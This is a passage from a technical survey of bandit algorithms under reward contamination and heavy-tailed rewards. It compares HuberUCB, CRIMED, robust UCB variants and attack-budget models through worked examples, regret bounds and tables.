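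The rewards 1, 2, 3, 2 and a false 1,000 have an average of 201.6 and a median of 2. With β = 2, Huber's estimate is 2.5, because the differences from 2.5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and a capped 2, which sum to zero. The estimate would still be 2.5 if the false reward were a billion. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the median.

For skewed rewards, Huber's estimate differs from the true mean by at most 2σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation. A larger β reduces this bias but increases the error that false values can cause, which is proportional to βε. Letting β grow like the square root of the number of observations works well for heavy-tailed rewards without an attacker, but it leads to linear regret when there is one, so β must then stay bounded.

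HuberUCB works like UCB, with Huber's estimate in place of the average:

1. If any arm has had fewer than some multiple of log t pulls, pull it.
2. Otherwise, add to each arm's estimate a confidence radius and an allowance for bias, and pull the arm with the highest sum.

The algorithm has to know each arm's standard deviation and ε, which must be below 1/5. The multiple in step 1 depends on ε. For Gaussian rewards with ε = 0.05, it is about 10, so each arm gets at least 140 pulls in a million rounds.

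Its theorem requires only that the genuine rewards have a finite variance, not that they are Gaussian or bounded. For symmetric rewards, the attack shrinks the gap from Δ to

Δ(p − ε) − 8βε,

where β is at least 4σ and p is the share of genuine rewards within β/2 of the mean. If this shrunken gap is positive but small compared with σ, HuberUCB pulls the worse arm of order σ² log T / (shrunken gap)² times.

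Once the gap is large compared with σ, increasing it further no longer reduces the number of pulls, and Basu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this. In their example with rewards of 0 or 1, any reasonable algorithm must pull a clearly worse arm at least about log T / ((1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)) times, which is about 8 pulls for a million rounds and ε = 0.1. A single reward of 0 from an advert that nearly always gets clicks would normally be strong evidence that something has changed, but under contamination it is weak evidence because the reward may be false.

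The upper bound is far higher. For ε below 0.1, the simplified theorem allows about 6,000 pulls of each worse arm in a million rounds, however large its gap. The theorem also requires the shrunken gap to be positive, which for the two adverts holds only while fewer than about 1.3% of page views are false. Plain UCB can cope with up to 16.7% because it uses the fact that clicks are 0 or 1.

Huber's estimate is slow to compute because the algorithm goes through all of an arm's past rewards at every update. Basu and colleagues give a faster version, SeqHuberUCB, which recomputes the estimate only when the number of rewards reaches a power of 2 and makes a quick correction in between. Its regret bound is three to four times higher than the original's. In their experiments it did about as well as the original, except with skewed rewards and heavy contamination.

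### What the HuberUCB experiments show

Basu and colleagues ran HuberUCB on three kinds of rewards with 0%, 3% and 5% false observations, 100 times each. They report that its regret grew logarithmically in every case after a short initial phase. EXP3 and two algorithms designed for heavy-tailed rewards matched this only when there were no false observations, and otherwise their regret grew linearly.

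Two of the three tests can't support that conclusion in the long run. In one, the rewards followed Student's distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and has heavier tails than the Gaussian, and the arms' means were 0.1, 0.95 and 1. The false rewards were around 100 for the two worse arms and around −1,000 for the best. With 3% false observations, the best arm's median falls from 1 to about 0.96, and the second-best arm's rises from 0.95 to about 0.99. Huber's estimate with the β used in the test moves even further. HuberUCB must therefore eventually settle on the second-best arm, which adds 0.05 to its regret per round. It avoids the worst arm, which would add 0.9 per round, and this probably explains the gap between it and the other algorithms.

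The test with clicks has a similar problem. The click probabilities were 0.1, 0.97 and 0.99, so the best two arms differed by 0.02, and an attacker who controls 3% of observations can hide a gap of 0.031. The false clicks even reversed the order of these two arms, giving the second-best an observed click rate of 97.1% and the best 96.0%. HuberUCB set each arm's β to a tenth of its standard deviation, which for clicks nearly determines the click probability. This may have helped the algorithm.

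In the test with skewed (Pareto) rewards, the best arm's mean was 0.57 and the next best 0.30. This test is the fairest of the three, because false rewards at these rates don't reverse the order of Huber's estimates. As in the simulations by Guan and colleagues, the theorem doesn't cover the settings tested. It requires β to be at least 4σ, and the three tests used 0.1σ, σ and 1.5σ.

### Rewards with only a finite variance

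If rewards can follow any distribution with finite variance, an attacker can hide a gap between two arms' means from every algorithm. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 10 with probability 1/99 and 0 otherwise, and another gives −10 with probability 1/99 and 0 otherwise. Both have a variance of about 1, and their means differ by about 0.2. An attacker who controls 1% of observations can replace them with −10 for the first arm and 10 for the second. Both arms then appear to give 10 in 1% of rounds, −10 in 1% and 0 in the rest.

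For Gaussian rewards with the same variance, 1% contamination can hide a gap of only 0.025. In general, this construction hides a gap of 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which shrinks like √ε as ε falls, whereas the largest gap that can be hidden with Gaussian rewards shrinks like ε. An observation of 10 is almost impossible under a Gaussian distribution with mean near 0, so a learner who knows that the rewards are Gaussian can ignore it. If rare large rewards may be genuine, they can make up much of an arm's mean, and the learner cannot tell them from false ones.

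Two papers on reinforcement learning, in which actions also change the situation the learner faces next, show that contaminated rewards can make an error of order √ε unavoidable. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) constructs two problems whose true values differ by order √ε but whose contaminated rewards have the same distribution, so any estimate must be wrong by that order in at least one of them. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a similar pair of problems for Q-learning, which learns the value of each action. Both constructions have a single situation and a single action, so in effect they concern one arm of a bandit.

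### The lower bound in CRIMED

The argument of Lai and Robbins compares the real world with an imaginary one in which a worse arm is the best. *CRIMED* extends it by letting the attacker choose false rewards in both worlds, so as to make them look as similar as possible. For an arm with reward distribution P, the important quantity is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between

- (1 − ε)P + εH, which is what the learner sees in the real world, and
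- (1 − ε)Q + εH′, which is what it sees in the imaginary world,

where H and H′ can be any distributions of false rewards, and Q can be any distribution in the permitted family whose mean is at least that of the best arm. If an algorithm does reasonably well on every problem against every attack, it must pull the arm at least about log T divided by this divergence.

In the advert example with ε = 0.05, the attacker's best choice is to lower the better advert's observed click rate from 0.6 to 0.57 and raise the worse one's from 0.4 to 0.43. This reduces the divergence from 0.081 to 0.039 and raises the leading term of the lower bound on regret from about 34 to about 70 clicks.

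| ε | Worst-case observed click rates | Showings of the worse advert, leading term of the lower bound | Regret, leading term of the lower bound | UCB's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 170 | 34 | 553 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 350 | 70 | 1,130 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 1,080 | 215 | 3,450 |
| 0.15 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 17,300 | 3,450 | 55,300 |

UCB's guarantee is about 16 times the lower bound in every row, so for clicks, contamination changes the difficulty of the problem much more than it changes this ratio.

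For Gaussian rewards, the paper derives exactly which false rewards do the most harm. Suppose two arms have means 0 and 1 and variance 1, and ε = 0.1. The attacker gives the worse arm false rewards above about 1.12 and the better arm false rewards below about −0.12, distributed so that no reward is more than 1.87 times as likely from one arm as from the other. This reduces the divergence between the arms' reward distributions from 0.5 to 0.14, and raises the lower bound on pulls of the worse arm over a million rounds from about 28 to about 98.

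All of these false values lie in the range of ordinary rewards. A reward of a million is obviously false, so extreme values help the attacker only if the learner's algorithm can't ignore them.

### The CRIMED algorithm

For Gaussian rewards with a known variance, the regret of the paper's algorithm comes close to this lower bound as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The algorithm adapts IMED (indexed minimum empirical divergence), Honda and Takemura's method for bandits without an attacker. Let Δ_min be the largest gap that the attacker can hide.

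1. Pull every arm a set number of times.
2. Call the arm with the highest median the leader.
3. For each other arm, add Δ_min to the difference between the leader's median and its own, since the attack may have hidden that much. Find the smallest divergence for two arms with this gap, multiply it by the arm's number of pulls and add the logarithm of that number.
4. For the leader, use only the logarithm of its number of pulls.
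5. Pull the arm with the lowest result, and go back to step 2.

The leader's result is at most log t, so any other arm is pulled only while its number of pulls times the divergence is below log t. Each such arm is therefore pulled about log T / divergence times in total, which matches the lower bound.

For a million rounds and ε = 0.1, step 1 pulls each arm about 300 times, which is more than the 98 in the Gaussian example. The authors think that only their proof needs these pulls, and they also tested a version, CRIMED*, that starts with a single pull of each arm. Unlike UCB with medians, CRIMED* can recover from a false first reward, because the smallest divergence can't exceed (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε), however large the apparent gap. This limit is 1.76 for ε = 0.1, so even if an arm's only observation is minus a million, CRIMED* goes back to it once the leader has had about six pulls.

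The proof covers any ε below one half. It relies on a new bound, valid over that whole range, on how far the median of contaminated Gaussian rewards can be from the true mean. Earlier bounds of this kind held only up to ε = 1/7 or 1/15.

The guarantee is close to the best possible only when T is extremely large. The finite-time theorem bounds the number of pulls by log T divided by the difference between the divergence and a correction, and the correction shrinks like 1/√(log log log T). For a million rounds and ε = 0.1, the correction is larger than the divergence for every gap, so the theorem gives no bound. The evidence for the algorithm at ordinary horizons comes from its experiments.

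### Three experiments with 1% contamination

The main experiments in *CRIMED* used three Gaussian arms with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, over 10,000 rounds, with 100 repetitions and ε = 0.01. They differ in the false rewards:

| False rewards, typical value for the three arms | Spread of the false rewards | Regret of IMED | Regret of CRIMED, CRIMED* and HuberUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
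| 1, 1 and 0.8 | standard deviation 1 | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| 10, 10 and −20 | standard deviation 1 | linear | logarithmic |
| 10, 10 and −20 | Cauchy distribution, infinite variance | linear | logarithmic |

In the first setting the best arm still has the highest observed average, so even IMED, which uses averages, does well. In the second, the 1% of false rewards lowers the best arm's average to 0.79 and raises the second arm's to 0.99. An algorithm that settles on the second arm loses 0.1 per round, or up to 1,000 over the game, while the leading term of the lower bound for these arms is about 100. The false rewards in the third setting are far more extreme, but the results were similar, as expected for algorithms that do not depend on the size of an extreme value.

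CRIMED and CRIMED* had similar regret, and both had lower regret than HuberUCB in all three settings. The comparison favours them because the genuine rewards were Gaussian with a known variance, as CRIMED assumes, whereas HuberUCB allows for a much wider class of distributions.

The experiments also included rewards that aren't quite Gaussian. A tenth of the genuine rewards came from a second Gaussian distribution centred at 3, and in one version 1% of the observations were also false. CRIMED can handle this by treating the unusual genuine rewards as contamination, which raises ε from 0.01 to about 0.11. The modified CRIMED* again did better than both IMED and HuberUCB. However, the larger ε means the learner needs larger gaps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest gap it can handle rises from 0.013 to about 0.15.

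The authors expect the results to extend to other symmetric distributions with a single peak. With skewed rewards, the median no longer estimates the mean, and the learner would have to trade off the error from the attack against the error from the skew, a problem they leave open.

### The smallest gap each guarantee covers

For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the guarantees can be compared by the smallest gap at which each of them promises logarithmic regret.

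| ε | CRIMED | med-E-UCB, general theorem | med-E-UCB, Gaussian corollary | HuberUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 2.10 | not covered |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.68 | 3.37 | not covered |

CRIMED's column gives the gap below which no algorithm can succeed, so it can't be improved. The general theorem of Guan and colleagues needs almost twice that gap at small ε, because its proof uses only the number of false observations and allows them to replace whichever genuine rewards would do the most damage. Its threshold would be the best possible against an attacker who chooses which observations to falsify. The Gaussian corollary then doubles the required gap, because it uses half of the gap to absorb the attack and keeps the other half as D, the margin between the quantiles.

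The corollary doesn't cover the simulation with ε = 0.3, in which the smallest gap was 2, although the general theorem does.

HuberUCB requires a much larger gap because its theorem covers every symmetric distribution with finite variance and has loose constants. The √ε construction shows that part of this is unavoidable. With ε = 0.1, some distributions with variance 1 need a gap of at least 0.71, though this is far below the 3.7 that HuberUCB requires.

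### Finding the best arm, and Thompson sampling

Sometimes the learner only has to name the best arm, and its losses while testing don't count. For this problem, Altschuler and colleagues look for the arm with the highest median instead of the highest mean, because their assumptions allow genuine rewards that have no mean, and because contamination makes the mean impossible to estimate without further assumptions. Several standard algorithms, including arm elimination, then work with little change, using medians and an allowance for the bias that the attack can cause.

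Altschuler and colleagues also estimate each arm's spread, using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. Extreme values can't move it far, whereas a single one can ruin an estimate of the variance. The measure is also useful outside best-arm problems, because HuberUCB and CRIMED both need the spread of the rewards, and Basu and colleagues recommend the same measure when the learner doesn't know that spread.

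*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* aims to find the arm with the highest mean, which becomes possible because it assumes that extreme genuine rewards are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. Its gap-based algorithm needs the fewest possible pulls, up to a constant factor, in the limit of very high confidence. Its other algorithm, a version of arm elimination, needs more pulls by a logarithmic factor.

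Thompson sampling has no comparable guarantee. The standard Gaussian version relies on each arm's average, so a few huge false values can ruin it just as they ruin UCB. *Bayesian Nonparametric Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) tested a more flexible version on rewards, a quarter of which came from a distribution with variance 100. Its average regret after 1,000 rounds was 100, compared with 131 for the next best method and 142 for a standard linear-Gaussian version. However, the standard deviation of the regret across runs was about 190. The outliers also had the same mean as the other rewards, so they added noise without favouring any arm, and the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker.

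Research on this attack model has moved slowly since 2024. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies bandits that must also stay within limits such as a spending cap, still cites HuberUCB and CRIMED as the results on unbounded contamination. Neither algorithm has a proof that covers skewed rewards at the smallest learnable gap.

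## Heavy-tailed rewards without an attacker

Extreme rewards can also be genuine. A rare order worth thousands may account for much of what an advert earns, so a learner that discards it as an outlier will underestimate the advert's value.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) introduced the standard model. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and rewards are independent and can be any size. The learner knows only that, for some power p between 1 and 2, the average of |reward|^p is at most a number u. The variance is finite when p = 2 but may be infinite when p is smaller, although the mean still exists. If u = 1, an arm can give a reward of 100 at most once in 10,000 pulls on average when p = 2, but as often as once in 1,000 when p = 1.5. Since nobody alters the rewards, clean and observed regret are the same.

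### Why neither the median nor the average works

Suppose one advert earns 6.25 on 6.4% of its showings and nothing on the rest, and another earns 6.25 on only 3.2%. Their means are 0.4 and 0.2, and both satisfy the model with p = 1.5 and u = 1. As with low click rates, both medians are zero, and trimming the top tenth of the rewards leaves only zeros, so neither method distinguishes the adverts.

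The average converges to the right value, but not reliably enough for UCB, whose confidence intervals must hold throughout a million rounds. For bounded rewards, the probability of a given error in the average falls exponentially with the number of pulls n. Bubeck and colleagues show that with heavy tails it may fall only like a power of 1/n. Their example is an arm that gives a huge reward with a tiny probability. For p = 2 and an error of 0.1, the reward is 0.2n and its probability is 25/n². One such reward among n pulls raises the average by 0.2, and the chance of seeing one is about 25/n. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes 25 million pulls, whereas a better estimator needs about 22,000 for the same reliability.

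### Three estimators of the mean

**The truncated mean** counts any reward above a threshold B as zero. The estimate may fail with probability δ.

- Dropping the rewards above B changes the mean by at most u/B^(p−1).
- The remaining rewards have an average square of at most uB^(2−p), so the noise in their average is of order √(uB^(2−p) log(1/δ) / n), plus a term of order B log(1/δ) / n.

Lowering the threshold B increases bias, and raising it increases noise. The bias and noise terms are of the same order when B^p = un / log(1/δ), so the threshold should rise with the number of observations n. The total error is then at most 4u^(1/p) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(1−1/p), which shrinks like 1/√n for p = 2 and like 1/n^(1/3) for p = 1.5.

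With δ = 1/T² and T = 1,000,000, this estimator ignores a payment of 6.25 if it comes within an advert's first 430 or so showings and counts it if it comes later. The estimator needs little memory, but the learner has to know p and u. It also drops rewards based on their distance from zero, so adding 1,000 to every reward would change which ones it drops.

**The median of means** splits an arm's rewards into about 8 log(1/δ) blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose each block's average is too high by some margin with probability at most 1/4. The median can be too high by that margin only if at least half of the block averages are. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks, and with this many blocks it is at most about δ.

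The number of blocks depends only on δ, and the error depends on how far rewards spread around their own mean, so shifting all rewards by the same amount doesn't change the error. Computing the estimate therefore requires no moment bound, as Bubeck and colleagues say, but UCB still needs p and the bound to calculate its margin of error.

**Catoni's estimator** works only for p = 2. It is the θ at which the values of ψ(α × (reward − θ)) sum to zero, where ψ is nearly linear around zero and can grow as slowly as a logarithm further out. Rewards near θ therefore count almost in full, and more distant ones count for progressively less. The scale α shrinks like 1/√n, so the range of rewards that count almost in full widens as data accumulate. The learner has to know a bound on the variance, keep all past rewards, and have pulled each arm at least 8 log t times by round t.

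### Robust UCB

Bubeck and colleagues put any of the three into UCB. In round t, their algorithm computes each arm's estimate with δ = 1/t², adds the matching margin of error, and pulls the arm with the highest sum. As with ordinary UCB, it pulls a worse arm only while the gap Δ is at most two margins. Since the margin shrinks like (log T / n)^(1−1/p), that takes of order log T / Δ^(p/(p−1)) pulls. Each of them adds Δ to the regret, which gives

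log T × (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1))

for each worse arm, multiplied by u^(1/(p−1)). For p = 2 this is log T / Δ, the same order as for bounded rewards. Finite variance is therefore enough, and the rewards need no maximum.

The constants differ a lot between estimators. The table assumes p = 2, rewards whose variance and average square are both at most 1, two arms with a gap of 0.2, and a million rounds.

| Estimator | What robust UCB must know | Memory per arm | Regret, at most about |
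|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean | p and a bound on the average of \|reward\|^p | constant | 8,800 |
| Median of means | p and a bound on the spread around the mean | of order log(1/δ) | 107,000 |
| Catoni | a bound on the variance | all past rewards | 2,200 |

(These figures are four times the published ones. The printed proof compares the gap with one margin where it needs two, which makes its constants too small by a factor of 2^(p/(p−1)) but doesn't affect the order of the bound.)

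As with bounded rewards, balancing ΔT against the sum over K arms of (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) gives a regret bound that holds for all gaps. The two are equal at Δ = (K/T)^(1−1/p), where the regret is K^(1−1/p) × T^(1/p). Robust UCB achieves this up to a factor of (log T)^(1−1/p). The next table shows how quickly the problem gets harder as p falls, for the same two arms and with constants omitted.

| p | (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) for a gap of 0.2 | The same, times log T | Worst case over all gaps |
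|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 69 | 1,400 |
| 1.75 | 8.6 | 118 | 3,600 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 345 | 12,600 |
| 1.25 | 625 | 8,600 | 72,500 |

The actual guarantee is much weaker for small p because the constants also grow. For p = 1.5 and u = 1, robust UCB with the truncated mean may need 1.8 million pulls to separate two arms with a gap of 0.2, which is more than the total number of rounds in the game.

### A large reward that is rarer on one arm

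Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these orders. Their proof uses two arms that each give either 0 or a large reward, 1/γ, where γ = (2Δ)^(1/(p−1)). The better arm gives the large reward with probability 2Δγ and the worse arm with probability Δγ. Setting p = 1.5 and Δ = 0.2 produces the two adverts that earn 6.25.

The adverts differ only in how often they give the large reward, so this is a click problem with very low click rates, and the Lai-Robbins bound applies. The worse advert must be shown about 1,300 times, which adds about 270 to the regret. For p = 1.25, the large reward is 39, and it comes in 1.02% of showings for one advert and 0.51% for the other. The worse advert must then be shown about 8,700 times, which adds 1,700 to the regret. In general, the regret of any reasonable algorithm is at least 0.4 × log T × (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) in the long run.

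The worst case over all gaps uses the same arms with a gap of (K/T)^(1−1/p). For two arms, a million rounds and p = 1.5, the gap is 0.0126 and the large reward is about 1,575. In a million pulls, the better arm gives the large reward 16 times on average and the worse arm 8 times. A learner that split the million rounds evenly between the arms would expect to see it 8 times from the better arm and 4 times from the worse one.

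### The leftover logarithm

Robust UCB's worst-case bound is higher than the lower bound by a factor of (log T)^(1−1/p). For a million rounds, this factor is 3.7 when p = 2 and 2.4 when p = 1.5. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that robust UCB's regret on some problems exceeds the lower bound by this factor, so a better analysis can't remove it.

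Their own algorithm, APE², replaces the margin of error with fresh random noise in each round, scaled by 1/n^(1−1/p). With suitable noise, the worst-case regret is of order K^(1−1/p) × T^(1/p) × log K, which is the best possible growth in T for a fixed number of arms. The estimator passes each reward through a logarithm-like function, as Catoni's does, and needs to know p but not u.

This increases regret more when the gap is large. With noise that gives the optimal worst-case bound, the gap-dependent bound contains (log T)^(p/(p−1)), which is log² T for p = 2 and log³ T for p = 1.5. The gap-dependent bound also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards' moments. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Ito and Li, 2025) lists another algorithm, Robust MOSS, whose worst-case bound has no extra logarithmic factor, but it requires both p and u as inputs.

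### If the learner doesn't know how heavy the tails are

The values of p and u describe rare events, so a learner can hardly estimate them from limited data. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) derives how much extra regret a learner incurs when p and u are unknown.

Suppose an algorithm stops pulling an arm after about n pulls that all gave 0. The arm may still give a reward of M with probability 1/n, since such an arm has about a 37% chance of giving only zeros in n pulls. Its mean is M/n, and the learner knows no upper bound on M. The average of |reward|^p is M^p/n, so we measure losses in units of its p-th root, M/n^(1/p). In these units the learner loses up to 1/n^(1−1/p) per round, or T/n^(1−1/p) over T rounds. Even if p = 2, an algorithm that stops after only log T pulls risks losing about 270,000 units in a million rounds.

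More exploration reduces this risk but raises the regret on easy problems, and no algorithm can avoid the trade-off. If both kinds of regret grow at the same rate in T, that rate must be at least of order T^(p/(2p−1)), which for p = 2 is T^(2/3) instead of √T. For two arms and a million rounds, that is about 12,600 instead of 1,400, ignoring constants. Genalti and Metelli match this rate up to logarithmic factors with an algorithm that pulls every arm on a fixed schedule, of order (T/K)^(2/3) times each for p = 2, and then commits to the arm with the highest median of means.

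The schedule depends on p, but the learner can set it as though p were 2. If p is really 1.5, the regret is of order 54,000 for the two arms, compared with 37,600 if it knows p and 12,600 if it knows u as well. The regret still grows more slowly than T for every fixed p, although no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly as p approaches 1. (APE² seems to escape the trade-off without knowing u, but the trade-off concerns guarantees that grow in proportion to the size of the rewards, and the guarantee for APE² grows much faster.)

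Further assumptions about the best arm can remove this extra regret. Genalti and colleagues showed in 2024 that one sufficient assumption is that, for every cutoff, the best arm's rewards above it in absolute value average zero or less. Tamás and colleagues later got similar results for symmetric rewards. Both assumptions exclude Pareto distributions, a standard model for sales and incomes, because their extreme values are all on the high side.

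*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives a condition that covers these distributions and is close to necessary. A set of rewards with a small total probability r may still not have occurred after about 1/r pulls. The average of the remaining rewards then has a standard error of about √(r × their variance). For every such set, the condition requires the part of the mean that comes from the unseen rewards to be at most a fixed multiple of this standard error. A margin based on the observed spread can then cover what the learner hasn't seen.

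Pareto rewards meet the condition if the tail isn't too heavy, because a sample without the very largest orders still contains some fairly large ones. An advert that very rarely earns 6.25 and otherwise earns 0 doesn't meet it, because the learner sees only zeros, with no spread, until the first payment.

Do and Nguyen's algorithm drops the 24 log T rewards furthest from the arm's median, 332 of them in a million-round game, and computes its margin from the rest. It needs the constants in the condition as input, but not p or u. If the best arm meets the condition, the regret from each worse arm is of order log T × (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) for that arm's own p. Any algorithm that achieves this for p = 2 when the best arm's reward is constant must have regret that grows like a power of T on some problem where the best arm breaks the condition. The proof's constants are so large that, with a standard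 deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the theorem allows billions of pulls of the worse arm, so it is informative only for very long games.

### Heavy-tailed losses that an opponent picks

*Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Heavy-Tailed Multi-Armed Bandits* (Huang, Dai and Huang, 2022) extends the model to adversarial bandits. Before the game, an opponent picks a loss distribution for each arm in each round, and may choose any whose p-th moment is below a fixed limit.

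Large losses are a serious problem for algorithms that divide each loss by the probability of drawing that arm. HTINF, a version of Tsallis-INF with power 1/p, ignores a loss if it exceeds a threshold of order (t × the arm's probability)^(1/p). In round 10,000 with p = 2, the threshold is of order 100 for an arm that the learner is almost certain to draw and 10 for an arm with probability 0.01. HTINF's regret is of order K^(1−1/p) × T^(1/p) against any such opponent. If the distributions never change, its regret is of order log T × (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)), summed over the worse arms. Up to constants, an opponent who picks the distributions therefore causes no more regret than the hardest fixed distributions.

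HTINF needs p and the moment limit as inputs. Huang and colleagues give another algorithm, AdaTINF, that needs neither and has worst-case regret of the same order. *uniINF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) achieves both guarantees at once without these inputs, up to logarithmic factors. In its algorithm, one scale sets both the learning rate and the threshold for ignoring losses. The algorithm leaves an oversized loss out of its estimates but uses a capped version of it to raise the scale, so the threshold adjusts to the losses that occur.

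These algorithms don't contradict Genalti and Metelli's lower bound, because they assume that the best arm's losses beyond any cutoff in size average zero or more, counting gains as negative losses. Ignoring these extremes therefore can't make the best arm look worse. If the extremes were large gains, ignoring them would make it look worse, and the error could become very large once the learner rarely drew that arm. The assumption suits network delays, where rare extremes are bad. It can fail for sales, where an advert may be best because of a few huge orders.

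Cheng and colleagues removed this assumption in 2024, but with extra logarithmic factors in the regret bound. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 2024 algorithm tests whether the losses look random and switches methods if they don't, and its bound for random losses contains log⁴ T where HTINF's has log T. Zhao and colleagues remove the assumption without these extra factors when the learner knows p and the moment limit. Their algorithm caps large losses, then subtracts a bonus from every arm's estimated loss that is just large enough to make up for what the cap may have hidden.

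Their bound also covers an attacker with budget C who acts before the draw, as long as the altered losses still obey the moment limit. The attack adds a term of order

C^(1/p) × (log T × the sum of (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)))^(1−1/p)

to the observed regret. For p = 2 this is the √(C log T / Δ) of Tsallis-INF. With C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.2, it is about 263 for p = 2 and about 700 for p = 1.5, constants aside.

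The same paper extends the method to linear bandits with d features and a fixed set of K arms. Its worst-case regret is of order √d × T^(1/p) × (log K)^(1−1/p), which matches the best known bound for random rewards. The lower bound has d^(1−1/p) in place of √d, so the optimal dependence on d is still unknown for p below 2.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers problems in which actions also change the learner's situation. If the learner knows how actions change it, the regret over T episodes is of order T^(1/p) against an opponent and log T for fixed distributions. If the learner has to learn this, the bound for fixed distributions becomes log² T, and the assumption about extreme losses is needed again.

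### Why a constant share of false rewards defeats these estimators

Estimators for heavy-tailed rewards include larger values as data accumulate, because they must eventually count the rare large rewards that are genuine. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the observations can exploit this.

If 1% of the better arm's observations are false rewards of −20, a truncated mean with p = 2, u = 1 and δ = 1/T² discards them until the arm has about 11,000 observations, when the threshold reaches 20. After that it counts every one, and the estimate drifts towards 0.2 below the true mean, which is enough to hide a gap of 0.2. An attacker who raises the size of the false rewards along with the threshold can cause a larger error. After a million observations, the threshold is 190 and the estimate is off by more than 1, while the margin of error has shrunk to about 0.02.

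The median of means fails because its number of blocks doesn't grow with the data. *GROS* (Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno, 2024) shows that estimators of this type tolerate false values in about half of the blocks, however many rewards each block holds. With 222 blocks, the estimator therefore tolerates about 111 false rewards. At ε = 0.01, more than half of the blocks contain a false reward once the arm has about 15,000 observations, and a large enough false value ruins its block's mean.

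Catoni's estimator has a similar weakness. With a variance of 1, it counts rewards within about 13 of the estimate almost in full after 10,000 observations, and those within about 130 after a million. This fits the simulations by Guan and colleagues, in which a UCB variant for heavy tails had linear regret under attack.

HuberUCB, from Basu and colleagues, avoids this by keeping its cap on each reward's influence fixed, but this biases it permanently if the rewards are skewed. No estimator can solve this problem completely, because an attacker can pass off false rewards as rare genuine ones. An attacker who controls 1% of the observations can hide a gap of 0.2 when the variance is 1, and a gap of 0.43 when p = 1.5 and u = 1. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) likewise shows that clean regret must grow in proportion to T in the related problem of contextual bandits with a contaminated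 share of rewards.

### Heavy tails and an attack budget together

A fixed budget is easier to combine with heavy tails, because the corrupted share of an arm's data shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Tani and Futami, 2026) studies linear contextual bandits with d features, where the reward noise has only a finite p-th moment. The attacker sees the learner's choice and the reward, then adds any amount to the reward, as long as the absolute changes total at most C.

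Their algorithm predicts each reward from the features, divides the prediction error by a scale, and caps the error's influence with a Huber loss. As in He and colleagues' method, an observation counts for less if the learner knows little about the option or if C is large. This weighting limits the attack's effect to about that of the noise.

If the learner knows p, C and a bound on the noise, the clean regret is of order

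d × T^(1/p) + d × C × T^((2−p)/(2p)),

up to logarithmic factors. For p = 2 this is d√T + dC, the same as for noise with light tails. For p = 1.5, T^((2−p)/(2p)) is T^(1/6), or 10 for a million rounds, so each unit of the attack budget adds about ten times as much to the bound. When nobody attacks, the bound matches the best known rate for heavy-tailed noise, though not the lower bound.

Tani and Futami say that the algorithm also works without knowledge of C, but their theorem for this case replaces C with an upper limit that the learner must supply, and it holds only if the true budget is within that limit. As with light-tailed noise, setting the limit to √T doesn't change the order of the bound for any p, but it gives no guarantee against larger attacks.

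The closest earlier method, by Yu and colleagues (2025), needs finite variance and takes longer to compute each choice as the rounds go on. Tani and Futami compared it with the new method over 5,000 rounds, with ten features and 20 options per round, and averaged the results over ten runs. The simulated attacker reversed the sign of the expected reward until it had used up a budget of 0 or 100. With finite-variance noise, the two methods had similar regret, but the new one ran several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite-variance Pareto noise, the older method's regret grew almost linearly even without an attack, while the new method's regret grew sublinearly at both budgets.

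## The same bandit problem under each attack model

Most researchers study one attack model at a time, each with its own measure of regret and assumptions about what the learner knows. Tani and Futami's guarantee is an exception that covers heavy tails and an attack budget together. The table compares the main models, with constants dropped. For more than two arms, log T / Δ means the sum of that term over the worse arms.

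| Model | What is capped | When the attacker moves | Regret | What the learner must know | Lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | clean | nothing | log T / Δ | log T / Δ |
| Adversarial bandit | the range of rewards, 0 to 1 | before the draw | observed | nothing | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| Per-round shift | each change, at b < Δ/2 | either | clean | nothing | Δ log T / (Δ − 2b)² | the same |
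| Budget before the draw | sum of changes, at C | before | clean | nothing | C + log T / Δ | the same |
| Budget before the draw | sum of changes, at C | before | observed | nothing | K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) | log T / Δ + √(C log T / Δ) |
| Budget after the draw, C known | sum of changes, at C | after | clean | C | KC + log T / Δ | the same |
| Budget after the draw, C unknown | sum of changes, at C | after | clean | nothing | √T + C², if clean-data regret is √T | √(KT) + KC² |
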